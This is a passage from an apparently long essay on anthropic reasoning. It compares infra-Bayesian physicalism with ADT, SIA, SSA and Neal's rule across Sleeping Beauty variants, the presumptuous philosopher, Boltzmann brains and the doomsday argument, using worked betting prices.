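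Under the best-off-copy rule, she buys in one colour only. On tails one winner is enough, since a second would not improve the best-off copy's outcome. On heads, buying in both colours guarantees a loss, which buying in one avoids half the time. She therefore never buys in both colours at any price above zero. At 30p a ticket, for example, buying in both is worth 20p to her and buying in one is worth 27.5p. A ticket is worth the same in either colour, so she has to pick one arbitrarily and stick to it.

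This behavior is coherent, and an ADT agent with the same preferences would do the same thing. A different rule would remove it without changing how the agent locates itself. But it is hard to believe that anyone offered a good bet in a red room and the same bet in a green room should want exactly one of them, and this adds to the case against the 2021 rule.

### What the date does to the price

The colours also have a strange effect on the summing Beauty. She pays up to 1/2 without them and up to 2/3 with them, although they give her no information about the day and don't affect the prize. If the rooms differ on tails with probability p, her limit is (1 + p)/(2 + p), which rises smoothly from 1/2 at p = 0 to 2/3 at p = 1.

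A difference between the two days changes her limit even if she sees it only after she decides. Suppose the rooms are white again, and the researchers show her a calendar each evening just before she falls asleep. On tails, "white room, bought, chocolate, Monday" and "white room, bought, chocolate, Tuesday" are two histories. The sum includes the chocolate in both, so her limit is 2/3. Without the calendar, it is 1/2 again. This is a version of the objection that a single pixel can turn one copy into two.

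If they show her the calendar in the morning instead, she can choose differently on different days. If the coin lands tails, she will buy on Tuesday at any price below £1, because she knows that the ticket wins. The table gives the most she will pay on Monday and her limits in the other two cases.

| Rule | No calendar | Calendar in the evening | Calendar in the morning, and it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
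| Best-off copy | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sum | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The last two columns reproduce the old dispute between thirders and halfers. A thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3 on waking and 1/2 on learning that it is Monday, which are the summing Beauty's limits. A standard halfer gives 1/2 and then 1/3, which are the averaging Beauty's limits. The averaging Beauty pays only 1/3 on Monday because the Monday copy's winnings on tails count for half of the average, whereas its loss on heads counts in full.

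The best-off-copy rule matches neither the halfer nor the thirder position. It makes Beauty refuse the ticket on Monday at any positive price, because if the coin landed tails, Tuesday's copy will buy a winning ticket anyway.

### What the theory shares with ADT, and what it adds

A physicalist Beauty and an ADT Beauty reason similarly. Both use the coin's ordinary chance of 1/2, choose for all their awakenings together, and let their preferences determine the rest. The resemblance comes from their decision theories. Armstrong describes ADT as the anthropic version of updateless and functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what its decision procedure should output wherever it runs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says that its agents also use functional decision theory.

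ADT and physicalism differ in how they justify treating the awakenings together. A causal decision theorist can reject Armstrong's third principle, because Monday's choice doesn't cause Tuesday's. Armstrong replies that selfish agents would all gain from agreeing to follow it. A physicalist needs no such agreement for identical awakenings. They are runs of one program on one input, so no computational universe has the program buying on Monday and refusing on Tuesday. This argument doesn't extend to agents that run different programs, while ADT has the beginnings of an account of them.

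The theory also restricts what Beauty can want. ADT allows any utility function, including one that counts two identical pleasures as twice as good as one. No physicalist loss function can do this, because the second pleasure leaves α unchanged. When the awakenings differ, summing the loss over them gives the same price as total utility in ADT, and averaging it gives the same price as average utility. When the awakenings are identical and nobody keeps a tally, a Beauty who maximizes total utility in ADT pays up to 2/3, but a physicalist Beauty can't have the equivalent preferences.

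Whether this restriction is justified depends on whether a second identical awakening adds any experience. If it doesn't, ADT allows a preference for something that doesn't exist. If it does, as Bostrom argued in defending Duplication, infra-Bayesian physicalism rules out a reasonable preference.

### Is refusing to give a credence an answer?

The researchers asked Beauty how confident she was, and she told them what she would pay for a ticket. Someone could fairly object that this doesn't answer their question.

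Armstrong argues in defence that the usual reasons for having a credence give no single answer here. Long-run frequencies give 1/2 if we count experiments and 1/3 if we count awakenings. Betting arguments depend on how she values her other awakening. Grading her accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose she must state a probability q for heads and receives a penalty equal to the square of her error, (1 − q)² on heads and q² on tails. If we add up the penalties over awakenings, she does best to state 1/3, because tails is penalised twice. If we average them, she does best to state 1/2. A physicalist who feels each penalty when it is imposed, in identical rooms, would state 1/2 under any of the three rules.

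Part of the question also disappears for a physicalist agent. Elga's first step compares being in the Monday awakening with being in the Tuesday one, given tails. For everything she cares about, these are the same run of the same program, so there is no further fact about which of them she is. In the second step, however, somebody tells her that it is Monday. This gives her a new history, and it makes sense to ask what she should do given that history.

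One could still derive a credence from the theory by weighting each outcome of the coin by the probability that it leads to a run on Beauty's present input. This gives heads 1/2 in the white room and 1/3 in a red room. This is SSA with the narrowest reference class, which, as *Anthropics* explains, gives full weight to every world that contains at least one exact copy of the observer. But the agent doesn't use these credences. In the red room, an averaging Beauty won't pay more than 1/2 for a ticket, even when they give it a 2/3 chance of winning.

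Whether the theory answers the question or avoids it depends on the case. When the awakenings are identical and each payoff stays in its own room, the theory gives a definite answer that doesn't depend on how she weighs her copies. She should act like a halfer because tails doesn't give her a second life to take into account, though a thirder will dispute that reason.

The complaint is stronger when the awakenings differ. Beauty bets like a thirder if she sums and like a halfer if she averages, and the theory doesn't determine which she should do. If she chose to average because she thought heads and tails were equally likely, she would be using the credence that the theory was supposed to do without. She needs an independent reason to prefer one rule, such as a view about whether two good lives are better than one. People do have such views, but rarely hold them firmly enough to determine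 how much to pay for a bet.

Beauty may also be curious about the coin without caring about any bet. A physicalist can tell her only that the chance was 1/2 and that her program would have run either way. That may be enough for an agent with no sense of being one copy rather than another. But if humans need the extra "theory of epiphenomena" that Kosoy and Appel suggested, a human Beauty who wakes in a red room still has a question that physicalism doesn't answer.

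## Does a universe with more observers count for more?

Sleeping Beauty wakes however the coin lands, so a physicalist learns very little about the coin from her waking. Our existence is stronger evidence when one theory makes it likely and another makes it unlikely. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours a theory in proportion to the number of observers it puts in our situation. A physicalist agent does much the same while such observers are rare, but once at least one is nearly certain to exist, additional observers no longer count in a theory's favour. The agent also mostly disregards universes so large that everything happens in them.

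### The presumptuous philosopher

The standard objection to SIA is a thought experiment about cosmology. In the version in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006), theory A implies that the universe contains about ten trillion intelligent species, theory B implies about ten, and the ordinary evidence favours neither. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes, without further evidence, that A is a trillion times more likely than B. Physicists then carry out an experiment that supports B. The philosopher replies that the chance of fraud, faulty equipment or bad luck is surely greater than one in a trillion, and continues to believe A.

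Bostrom took this as a reason to reject SIA. In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) call the result a "patent absurdity", because anyone could make a hypothesis more probable just by adding that it produces a huge number of observers.

But it is also hard to believe that existing is never evidence of anything. In Neal's example of the Sailor's Child, a sailor visits two ports, and a woman in each wants to have a child with him. He tosses a coin. On tails he has a child with each of them. On heads he has only one, with the woman whose port is listed first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, which he hasn't read. You are his child and know all this, but you have never seen the book. How likely is it that you are an only child?

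Neal puts the probability of heads at 1/3. On tails you were certain to be born, while on heads you had a 1/2 chance, so your birth makes tails twice as likely as heads. Your mother would reason the same way about having had you. If you later find that your city comes first in the book, you were certain to be born either way, and the probability returns to 1/2. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of observers, and any account of existence as evidence should agree with it.

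### How existence affects a choice

Kosoy and Appel write that hypotheses which give the agent a relatively high probability of existing will, and should, influence its policy more strongly. They don't say by how much, but we can work it out from how the agent scores policies.

Suppose the agent is choosing between two actions on some history. For each hypothesis, let ζ be its prior probability and P the probability it gives to the universe running the agent on that history at least once. If the universe never does so, the choice makes no difference. If it does, let Δ be the average extra loss from taking the second action instead of the first. Switching from the first action to the second then changes the policy's score by the sum of ζ × P × Δ over the hypotheses. This assumes that each hypothesis gives ordinary probabilities for what happens, with Knightian uncertainty only about the outputs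 of programs. When the stakes are equal, a hypothesis therefore influences the choice in proportion to its prior and to the chance that the agent exists in that situation at all.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism gives the right answer in the Sailor's Child problem. The two possible children lead different lives in different cities, so they have different histories. The universe runs your history with probability 1/2 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, so tails has twice the influence.

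Suppose a universe has N planets, each with an independent 0.001 chance of hosting a run of the agent on its present history. The probability of at least one run is 1 − 0.999^N. SIA instead uses the expected number of runs, 0.001 × N.

| Planets | Expected runs | Chance of at least one | Weight under SIA | Weight for a physicalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00996 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 10 | 9.6 |
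| 1,000 | 1 | 0.632 | 100 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.99995 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 100 | almost 1 | 10,000 | 100 |

The last two columns compare each universe with the one that has ten planets. The two rules nearly agree up to a hundred planets, because two or more runs are so unlikely that the expected number of runs almost equals the chance of at least one. The physicalist's weight levels off beyond a few thousand planets. It can't exceed about 100, because the probability of a run is 0.00996 with ten planets and can't rise above 1.

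Suppose the universe has either 10 planets or 100,000, with a prior of 1/2 each. The agent can buy a ticket that immediately pays £1 worth of chocolate if there are 100,000. It will pay up to £1/(1 + 0.00996), or about 99p, for the ticket. Its prior stays at 1/2 throughout. It will pay this much because it probably doesn't exist in the small universe, so the money it would lose there hardly matters.

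### Does this make the agent less presumptuous?

The ceiling on the weight is too high to matter for anyone with a human memory. Neal estimates how large a universe would have to be for us to expect a second person with exactly your memories. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and even if each stored only one bit, there would be around 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of memories. The observable universe would contain only about 10⁴² observers even if every star had an inhabited planet. Ten trillion species are far too few to make a copy of the philosopher likely, so the full factor of a trillion counts in favour of theory A.

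A physicalist with the philosopher's memories would therefore bet as the philosopher does and ignore the experiment. Suppose the equipment gives the wrong answer once in a million times and the result supports B. Under A, the chance that the universe contains this physicalist with this result in its memory falls by a factor of a million, so A is still favored by about a million to one.

The ceiling is more relevant to programs that remember little. If a program has received only twenty random bits, a few million runs of it in a universe make any particular history almost certain to occur, and adding more runs then makes no difference. But the agent's presumption then depends on how much irrelevant detail it has recorded, which seems no better a basis for cosmology than a reference class.

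### Neal's full non-indexical conditioning

Neal reached nearly the same rule fifteen years before Kosoy and Appel, without any of their mathematics. Under his rule, full non-indexical conditioning, you take account of the fact that someone in the universe has all your memories, but not the fact that this someone is you.

This may seem to throw away useful information, so Neal tests it on an ordinary experiment. There are between 1 and 20 subjects, with every number equally likely. Each tosses a coin three times in a separate room, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you consider only that some subject recorded this sequence, then 20 subjects are about 7.4 times as likely as one. Neal considers this wrong. You had to get some sequence, so which one you got should not affect the odds, but being recruited should make 20 subjects 20 times as likely as one.

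The answer becomes 20 once you include the rest of your memories, such as your school and your taste in music. The chance that any one subject matches all of them is tiny, so the chance that at least one does is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects.

A physicalist agent would use the factor of 7.4 if the three tosses were its whole input. Three tosses have only eight possible sequences, so twenty subjects couldn't all have different histories. The theory treats an agent's complete history as Neal treats a person's complete memory, and the answer Neal calls a mistake is correct for an agent with almost nothing to remember.

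Neal also says that real awakenings are never identical. For example, a fly might crawl up Beauty's wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. Her exact experience then has two chances to occur on tails and one on heads, so Neal is a thirder. For a physicalist whose camera picks up the fly, the awakenings would be divergent copies, and her bets would depend on how she weighs those copies.

Neal defends the preference for more observers when theories differ on how densely observers are spread, rather than on the size of the universe. Neal's example is a 1983 theory by Marochnik, in which earth-like planets can form only at certain distances from the centre of the galaxy. Suppose a tenth of the galaxy is suitable under this theory, while under an alternative that is initially just as plausible, such planets form everywhere. Astronomers then measure the Sun's position and find it inside the suitable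 region. The table gives the odds of Marochnik's theory against the alternative.

| | Before the measurement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| SIA, or Neal's rule | 1 to 10 | 1 to 1 |
| SSA with all observers in the class | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Physicalist, if copies are rare | 1 to 10 | 1 to 1 |
| Physicalist, if a copy is certain on both theories | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

In the first three rows the measurement favours Marochnik's theory by a factor of ten, and the dispute is about where the odds should start. Starting at 1 to 10 doesn't seem presumptuous, because the theory rules out nine tenths of the places where we might have lived. In the last row the measurement has no effect. If the universe is large enough to contain a copy of the agent inside the region under either theory, some copy will record that result whichever theory is true. (For the physicalist these are odds of influence, and equal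 stakes are assumed.)

Neal draws no clear conclusion about theories that differ in the size of the universe, which is the case where the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning looks least reasonable.

### Other ways to weigh a universe

SSA with the narrowest reference class again gives the same weights as the physicalist, but a wider class gives different ones. If each planet has one observer and all of them belong to the class, the universe's size makes no difference, because the expected fraction of the class that matches the agent is 0.001 whether there are ten planets or 100,000.

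Azhar and colleagues also compare observers only with others in exactly the same subjective state, but they count those observers. In their example, a theory gives universe 1 a probability of 1/3 and universe 2 a probability of 2/3. Universe 1 contains one observer in your state, who will have a heart attack within a day. Universe 2 contains two, one of whom will. Multiplying each universe's probability by its number of observers gives universe 1 a weight of 1/3 and universe 2 a weight of 4/3. Observers who will have a heart attack account for three fifths of the total weight, so you should expect to have one with a probability of 60 per cent.

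A physicalist gives the universes weights of 1/3 and 2/3, because the two observers are still duplicates. The physicalist can conclude that the history with a heart attack is certain to occur and the history without one has a 2/3 chance. The theory gives no single probability that "you" will have a heart attack.

Azhar and colleagues say that their rule avoids the presumptuous philosopher, since they count observers only to work out what a given theory predicts and not to choose between theories. However, the rule's results then depend heavily on what counts as one theory. If a single theory says that an early random event produced either ten species or ten trillion, the rule makes ten trillion almost certain, but it doesn't if the two numbers come from rival theories. A physicalist treats the two cases alike, because the agent's prior for a hypothesis is multiplied by the chances within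 it. Kosoy and Appel proved that the bridge transform gives the same result whether one combines such hypotheses before or after applying it, as long as the physical state records which one is true. This consistency is an advantage of their theory, although the theory also shares the philosopher's presumption.

Another approach, UDASSA, gives more weight to observers that shorter programs can specify. The name combines the universal distribution, which favours whatever short programs can produce, with the absolute self-selection assumption. Wei Dai proposed it on a mailing list in the late 1990s and has since rejected it. In the usual picture, a program describes a world and then locates one observer in it, and each extra bit in the program halves the observer's weight.

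If all the addresses in a universe are equally long, picking out one planet takes about 3.3 bits when there are ten and 16.6 bits when there are 100,000. This divides each observer's weight by the number of planets, which cancels the advantage of having more planets. Real addresses would differ in length, though, and observers in easily described places would get more weight. Nobody knows what the shortest programs are, so it is hard to say what UDASSA implies.

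| Rule | Weight of 100,000 planets compared with 10 |
|---|---|
| SIA | 10,000 |
| Physicalist, Neal's rule, or SSA with the narrowest class | 100 |
| SSA with one observer per planet in the class | 1 |
| UDASSA, with equally long addresses | 1 |

Some supporters of UDASSA have concluded that a mind gets more weight if it runs on a computer with thicker wires, since a larger object is easier to locate. An infra-Bayesian physicalist agent can ignore the thickness of the wires, because its hypotheses don't need to specify the observer's location.

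### What the ceiling costs

An agent that asks only whether it exists somewhere will learn very little in a large universe. Suppose two theories agree that there are 100,000 planets, and each planet again has a 0.001 chance of hosting the agent. An instrument should show green under one theory and red under the other. The instrument is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently on each planet, and the agent sees green.

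A green reading would normally favour the green theory by 99 to 1. With only ten planets, the ratio would still be within a fraction of a per cent of that. With 100,000 planets, the green theory makes it almost certain that at least one copy sees green. Under the red theory, the expected number of such copies is 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1, and the chance of at least one is 0.63. The reading therefore favours the green theory by only 1.6 to 1 for an agent that sums over its distinct histories. If the agent averages over those histories instead, the ratio is about 2.2 to 1.

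The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki argued that all we know is that our data exist at least once. They considered two models of a universe that goes through many cycles. In one, every cycle is red, and in the other, only some are red and the rest are blue. They concluded that if both models contain infinitely many red cycles, seeing red gives no reason to prefer either, even if red is very rare in the second. Azhar and colleagues object that this reasoning would make science impossible if the universe were large enough.

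They compare it to drawing a white ball from one of two urns, chosen at random. The first contains 2 white balls and 8 black, and the second contains 8 white and 2 black. The probability that the ball came from the first urn is 1/5. Someone who considered only whether the urn contains at least one white ball would stay at 1/2.

A physicalist who makes a single draw gets 1/5 like everyone else, since the universe runs the agent on the observation "white" with probability 0.2 or 0.8. But if ten copies of the agent each drew a different ball from the same urn, some copy would see white whichever urn it was, and the theory would give 1/2. The comparison with ordinary science is therefore fair to the physicalist only in a large universe. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent in a large enough universe has little reason to care what it does.

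### When everything happens anyway

Kosoy and Appel expect a universe full of copies to have little effect on the agent's policy, and a guessing game shows why. The agent predicts whether it will see 0 or 1, and its loss is 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Under one hypothesis, the agent sees both values.

If the agent predicts 0, the copy that sees 0 is right and the copy that sees 1 is wrong. If it predicts 1, the reverse is true. Either way, the copies' lowest loss is 0, their total loss is 1 and their average loss is 1/2. Now suppose the agent gives this two-copy universe a prior of 0.98, with 0.015 for a universe that shows only 0 and 0.005 for one that shows only 1. The two-copy universe adds the same amount to the score of both predictions, so the agent predicts 0, as it would if it had never considered that universe.

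The same thing happens in longer games. If a universe shows the agent every sequence of three bits, it contains eight copies of the agent by the end. Whatever rule the agent uses to predict the bits, one copy makes no mistakes, three make one mistake, three make two and one makes three. A different rule changes only which copies make fewer mistakes.

The result depends on the prizes being equal. If correctly predicting 1 earned twice as much as correctly predicting 0, the agent would do better to predict 1 in the universe that shows both values, and that universe's prior of 0.98 would outweigh the other hypotheses. But that universe doesn't contain every sequence of observations, because no copy receives the larger prize unless it predicts 1. In a universe that ran the agent through every sequence, some copy would see itself receive the larger prize whatever it had predicted. If the agent's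 loss depends only on what it observes, every policy has the same loss in such a universe, because every policy leads to one copy for each sequence of observations. This is true whether the agent counts the loss of the best-off copy, the sum over copies or the average.

The exception is an agent whose loss depends only on its actions. If it wants never to tell a lie, it still decides whether it lies, even in a universe where everything happens to it. Kosoy and Appel call such an agent contrived. That may be true of an agent that cares only about its actions, but it is common to care about them to some extent. A person who refuses to break a promise, whatever the consequences, has preferences of this kind. If an agent also cares about other things, a universe where everything happens would affect its decisions only through its preferences about its own actions.

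### Boltzmann brains

The problem of large universes arises in standard cosmology because of Boltzmann brains, which are observers that form by chance and have false memories. According to the standard model, the universe will become almost empty and go on expanding. Azhar and colleagues explain that such a universe stays at a temperature of about 2 × 10⁻³⁴ electronvolts, so low that a brain is extremely unlikely to form at any given time. But if the vacuum is stable, the expansion never ends, and Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers by an infinite factor.

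Some of these brains have exactly your present thoughts. By any rule that counts observers, you are then almost certainly one of them and should expect your surroundings to dissolve at any moment. Azhar and colleagues don't think their own survival refutes the theory, because a Boltzmann brain has no reason to trust its memory of having survived. They agree with the physicist Sean Carroll that such theories are "cognitively unstable", meaning that nobody could have good reason to believe one if it were true. They conclude that pursuing these theories is pointless, since science would be impossible if one were correct.

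The number of Boltzmann brains in a universe doesn't matter to an infra-Bayesian physicalist. A brain with the same memories as an ordinary observer is a duplicate, so it changes nothing. If there is no such observer, the agent can ignore the brain under the fair counterfactual, provided the universe never ran the past that the brain remembers. A selfish agent also leaves that brain's experiences out of its loss.

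This protection fails in the universes that worry cosmologists, because the universe can run the earlier stages of a history anywhere and in any order. Short memories are easier to produce by chance than long ones. Suppose each additional stage makes a brain a thousand times rarer. A universe large enough to contain about ten brains that remember five stages should then contain about ten thousand that remember the first four, ten million that remember the first three, and so on. The earlier stages are practically certain to exist somewhere, so by the theory's definition the memories are real. The rule excludes only lone brains in universes too small to have been expected to produce them. (It also excludes memories of actions that the program would not have taken, and these remain false however large the universe is.)

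In an eternal universe, then, the agent lives through every sequence of observations, and Kosoy and Appel have to rely on their other argument, that an agent that cares only about its observations will ignore the eternal universe because its choices there make no difference. In practice this is close to what Azhar and colleagues recommend. They set the theory aside because nobody could do science if it were true, though neither reason makes the theory less likely to be true.

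Neal thinks that anyone who takes an infinite universe seriously should ask how it affects ordinary ethics, because there seems little reason to strive for a good outcome here if every outcome will happen somewhere.

The physicalist agent escapes this paralysis by acting as if the universe were smaller, but that can lead to a new kind of presumption. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that the universe is eternal, and someone offers it a 1p ticket that immediately pays out £1 worth of chocolate if the universe is eternal. Buying the ticket gains nothing in an eternal universe, where some copy gets the chocolate anyway, and loses a penny in a smaller one. The agent therefore refuses the ticket at any price above zero, however strong the evidence for an eternal universe.

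## Does a physicalist agent accept the doomsday argument?

A selfish physicalist agent rejects the doomsday argument if everyone else runs a different program. If the other people are its divergent copies, its bets depend on how it combines their gains. An agent that averages the gains bets exactly as if it accepted the argument. Kosoy and Appel's 2021 post doesn't discuss the doomsday argument, but both results follow from its definitions.

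### A thousandfold shift

The argument starts from a person's birth rank, her place in the order in which all humans are born. *The Noonday argument* (Brian Lacki, 2023) cites an estimate of 109 billion births so far. Suppose for simplicity that her rank is 100 billion, and that she considers two hypotheses, that humanity dies out after 200 billion births or after 200 trillion. From what she knows about wars, diseases and asteroids, she gives each a probability of 1/2.

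SSA, with all humans in the reference class, treats her rank as a random draw. The chance of drawing her rank is one in 200 billion under the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion under the second, so her rank favours early extinction by 1,000 to 1. Her credence in early extinction rises from 50 to 99.9 per cent. If she had started at 10 per cent, she would end at about 99 per cent.

SIA cancels this shift. Under SIA, the odds before she takes her rank into account are 1,000 to 1 for the longer future, because that future contains a thousand times as many people she might be. Learning her rank then shifts the odds towards the shorter future by the same factor, which returns her to even odds.

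In a popular version of the argument, the physicist J. Richard Gott says it would be strange to live very near the beginning or end of history. If our place is random, we can be 95 per cent confident that between about 3 billion and 4.3 trillion people are still to be born. Lacki answers with a parable in which a teacher says it would be just as strange to live at the exact centre. The teacher is 95 per cent confident that the number of future births does *not* lie between 98 and 119 billion, so there could be many trillions or none.

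Both intervals are valid if our place in history is a random draw, and we could exclude any other point in the same way. Lacki concludes that the argument depends on SSA's rule that any particular rank becomes less likely as the total number of people rises, not on the beginning or end being special.

The same rule can lead to solipsism. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that you are the only conscious being. If 100 billion people are real, SSA gives you one chance in 100 billion of being this one, whereas solipsism makes it certain. The odds then favor solipsism by 100 to 1. Lacki avoids this by dividing solipsism into separate hypotheses about which person is the real one, so the hypothesis that it's you gets only a small share of the one in a billion. This doesn't help against the doomsday argument, because a long history can't have its late people without its early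 ones.

### The ordinary case

A hypothesis influences a physicalist agent's choice in proportion to its prior and to the chance, under that hypothesis, that the universe runs the agent on its present history. That history includes everything the agent has learned about when it lives. The two hypotheses are the same for the first 100 billion births, so this history is equally likely under both, and the agent's birth rank doesn't favour either.

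The people born later run other programs, so they don't make it less likely that the universe runs the agent's program, and the agent has no reference class in which to count them. It would therefore pay up to 50p for a ticket that immediately gives it £1 worth of chocolate if humanity will end at 200 billion births.

An agent that had no idea of the date would favour the long future, as SIA does, because its history would have a thousand times as many chances to occur, however unlikely it was at any one birth. Once the agent learned its birth rank, only that birth would matter, and the odds would be even again. Real people skip the first stage because their memories are full of clues about the date.

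A physicalist can still accept a doomsday argument about someone else. Lacki distinguishes two kinds of visitor who might come across a civilisation. To see why the difference matters, suppose the civilisation lasts either 10,000 years or 10 million, and a visitor finds it 5,000 years old.

- If the visitor was certain to arrive at some random point in the civilisation's existence, the chance of arriving in this particular year was one in 10,000 or one in 10 million. The visitor's history is a thousand times likelier if the civilisation is short-lived.
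- If the visitor chose a random year from the galaxy's ten billion, the chance was one in ten billion either way, and the civilisation's age tells the visitor nothing about how long it will last.

A physicalist would reason in the same way, because the visitor is a single agent whose history is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. The inhabitants should also be alarmed if every civilisation gets exactly one visit. But if visits happen at a steady rate for as long as a civilisation lasts, a visit this year is equally likely under both hypotheses.

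### Ten copies or a thousand

The case is harder when the agent's own copies make up the population. Suppose an experimenter flips a fair coin to decide whether to create 10 or 1,000 copies of the agent, each in a room with a different number on the wall. The copy in room 7 can buy a ticket that immediately gives its holder £1 worth of chocolate if there are 10 copies. Nobody else receives an offer, and the copies' lives are otherwise equally good.

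The number on the wall makes these copies divergent. The universe runs the agent on "room 7" whichever way the coin falls, so both hypotheses keep their full influence. But the other copies now enter the agent's loss function, and the rule for combining them affects the price. If the ticket costs x, buying it changes the expected value as follows:

- With the sum, the change is ½(1 − x) − ½x, so the agent pays up to 1/2.
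- With the average, the gain counts for a tenth and the loss for a thousandth. The change is ½(1 − x)/10 − ½x/1,000, so the agent pays up to 100/101, or about 99p.
- With the best-off copy, the change is ½(1 − x), because if the ticket loses, some other copy has lost nothing. The agent buys at any price below £1.

If the reference class includes all the copies, SSA gives a probability of 100/101 that there are ten. The averaging agent's price matches these doomsday odds exactly.

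To see what the best-off-copy rule is doing, suppose the experimenter instead offers the opposite ticket, which pays £1 if there are 1,000 copies.

| Rule | Most it pays for "ten copies" | Most it pays for "1,000 copies" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average | 100/101 | 1/101 |
| Best-off copy | 1 | 1 |

The prices in each of the first two rows add up to 1, as prices based on probabilities should. Those in the last row add up to 2, so the most this agent will pay for a ticket doesn't indicate how likely it thinks the ticket is to win. If it had to choose one of the two tickets, it would take the cheaper one, as we would expect from someone who gave the coin even odds.

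### When do the copies see their numbers?

If the copies never learn their numbers, the experimenter has to make them all the same offer. They are then duplicates, like Beauty's identical awakenings, and all three rules give a limit of 1/2.

The experimenter could also make the offer in identical rooms and reveal the numbers afterwards. The copies then all make the same decision but end up with different histories. If they buy at price x, the summing agent gains 10(1 − x) if there are ten copies and loses 1,000x if there are a thousand, so it will pay at most 1/101.

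| Rule | Never see the number | See it after buying | See "7" before buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1/2 | 1/101 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| Best-off copy | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the last two columns, the summing agent's prices match SIA's odds before and after it learns its number, and the averaging agent's prices match SSA's.

### A preference that looks like a belief

Sharing the ticket shows that the averaging agent in room 7 isn't really confident that there are only ten copies. Suppose that if the agent buys, every copy pays x, and every copy gets £1 worth of chocolate if there are ten. The average gain is now 1 − x with ten copies and −x with a thousand, so the agent pays no more than 1/2. An agent that was 99 per cent sure there were ten copies would pay far more. The agent's earlier price was high because one copy's gain has a larger effect on the average of a small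 group.

This can also happen in the ordinary case, because a physicalist need not be selfish. Its loss could depend on the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. A private ticket on early extinction would then be worth up to 1,000/1,001 of a pound to it, even though the other people run different programs and the agent still learns nothing from its birth rank.

Armstrong found the same effect in ADT. An average utilitarian chooses between two coupons that are equally likely to pay £1. One pays if an event that ensures humanity's survival occurs, and the other pays if an unrelated event occurs. If each event has a probability of 1/2 and the population sizes are those used above, the agent values the second coupon about 500 times as much as the first, because the second may pay out in a world with few people to average over. Armstrong says this looks like a fear of doom but is just a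 quirk of the agent's preferences. The shared ticket supports this interpretation, at least for an agent that uses the coin's ordinary chance throughout.

This quirk can still cause problems. Lacki mentions a paradox described by Bostrom in which SSA seems to let people influence past events by prolonging humanity's lifespan. A similar trick with copies illustrates the problem for an averaging physicalist.

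Suppose the agent will lose £1 if a fair coin lands tails, and it arranges for tails also to create 999 divergent copies that lose nothing. Under SSA, the original assigns heads a probability of 1,000/1,001 before the toss. The physicalist assigns 1/2 but still favours the arrangement, because averaging the £1 loss over a thousand copies reduces it to 0.1p, so its expected loss falls from 50p to 0.05p. The agent therefore has an incentive to respond to every misfortune by creating luckier copies, even though this doesn't affect the coin. That seems a good reason not to make an agent average losses over its copies.

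### Lacki's separate treatment of rank

Lacki rejects the self-applied doomsday argument without using infra-Bayesian physicalism or appealing to preferences. Lacki separates physical facts, such as how many people will ever live, from indexical facts, such as which of those people one is, and holds that an indexical fact can't by itself make a physical theory more or less likely.

In the doomsday case, both theories imply that somebody has the 100-billionth rank. When that person learns her rank, she can rule out being anyone else, but she learns nothing that distinguishes between the theories. Lacki adds that a person with your memories could only have been born at about your point in history, so treating your rank as a random draw from all of history is misleading. Tomasik reached a related view in a 2015 addition to his essay, where he recommends thinking of yourself as all your copies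 at once and using ordinary prior probabilities.

In practice, a reasoner following Lacki calculates credences by first dividing each theory into detailed versions that specify who observes what. The reasoner then assigns each version a provisional credence for each place they might occupy. The overall credence is a weighted average of these, and the weights change as the reasoner learns where they are. A theory that lost credence because the reasoner might have been somewhere else can therefore regain it. Lacki acknowledges that this is not strictly Bayesian.

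Lacki's variants of Sleeping Beauty let us compare this method with physicalism. The researchers choose between a short run and a long run, and Beauty initially gives each a probability of 1/2. They wake her and tell her that it is Monday. The table gives Lacki's credence that the run is long, followed by the most a physicalist would pay for a ticket that pays £1 in the room if it is. If a run has only one awakening, on a random day, that day is equally likely to be Monday or Tuesday.

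| Short run | Long run | Lacki | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Both days | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday | One random day | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| One random day | Both days | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The first row has the structure of the doomsday argument, and Lacki agrees with the summing physicalist there. In the second row, everyone agrees that Beauty's being awake on Monday is ordinary evidence for the short run, because she might have been asleep that day under the long run.

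The third row repeats the case of the red and green rooms, with days in place of colours. Ordinary updating would favour the long run whichever day the researchers announced. Lacki considers this absurd and prevents it by adding "virtual observers" to the short run, which carry no credence at first but change the weights. Lacki admits that it is unclear what these observers are and that the method still needs a full theory of where to put them. The summing physicalist makes no such adjustment, so its limit rises to 2/3, as it did with the colours. The averaging physicalist stays at 1/2, but in the first row it bets like someone who accepts the doomsday argument, so neither rule matches Lacki's credences in every row.

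Lacki and the physicalist can also disagree about dangers that humanity has already survived. Suppose one theory gives a civilisation like ours a 10 per cent chance of surviving the invention of nuclear weapons, another gives it 90 per cent, and the universe contains fifty such civilisations. Lacki first considers whether at least one gets as far as we have. This is 99.5 per cent likely even on the pessimistic theory, so our survival until now barely counts against that theory. Lacki treats any further survival as ordinary evidence, but leaves open the date from which to start counting.

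For a physicalist with a human's memories, fifty civilisations are far too few to make its exact history likely. This history therefore remains nine times as probable under the optimistic theory, so humanity's survival until now favours that theory by 9 to 1.

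## Can a physicalist agent be convinced that it is in a simulation?

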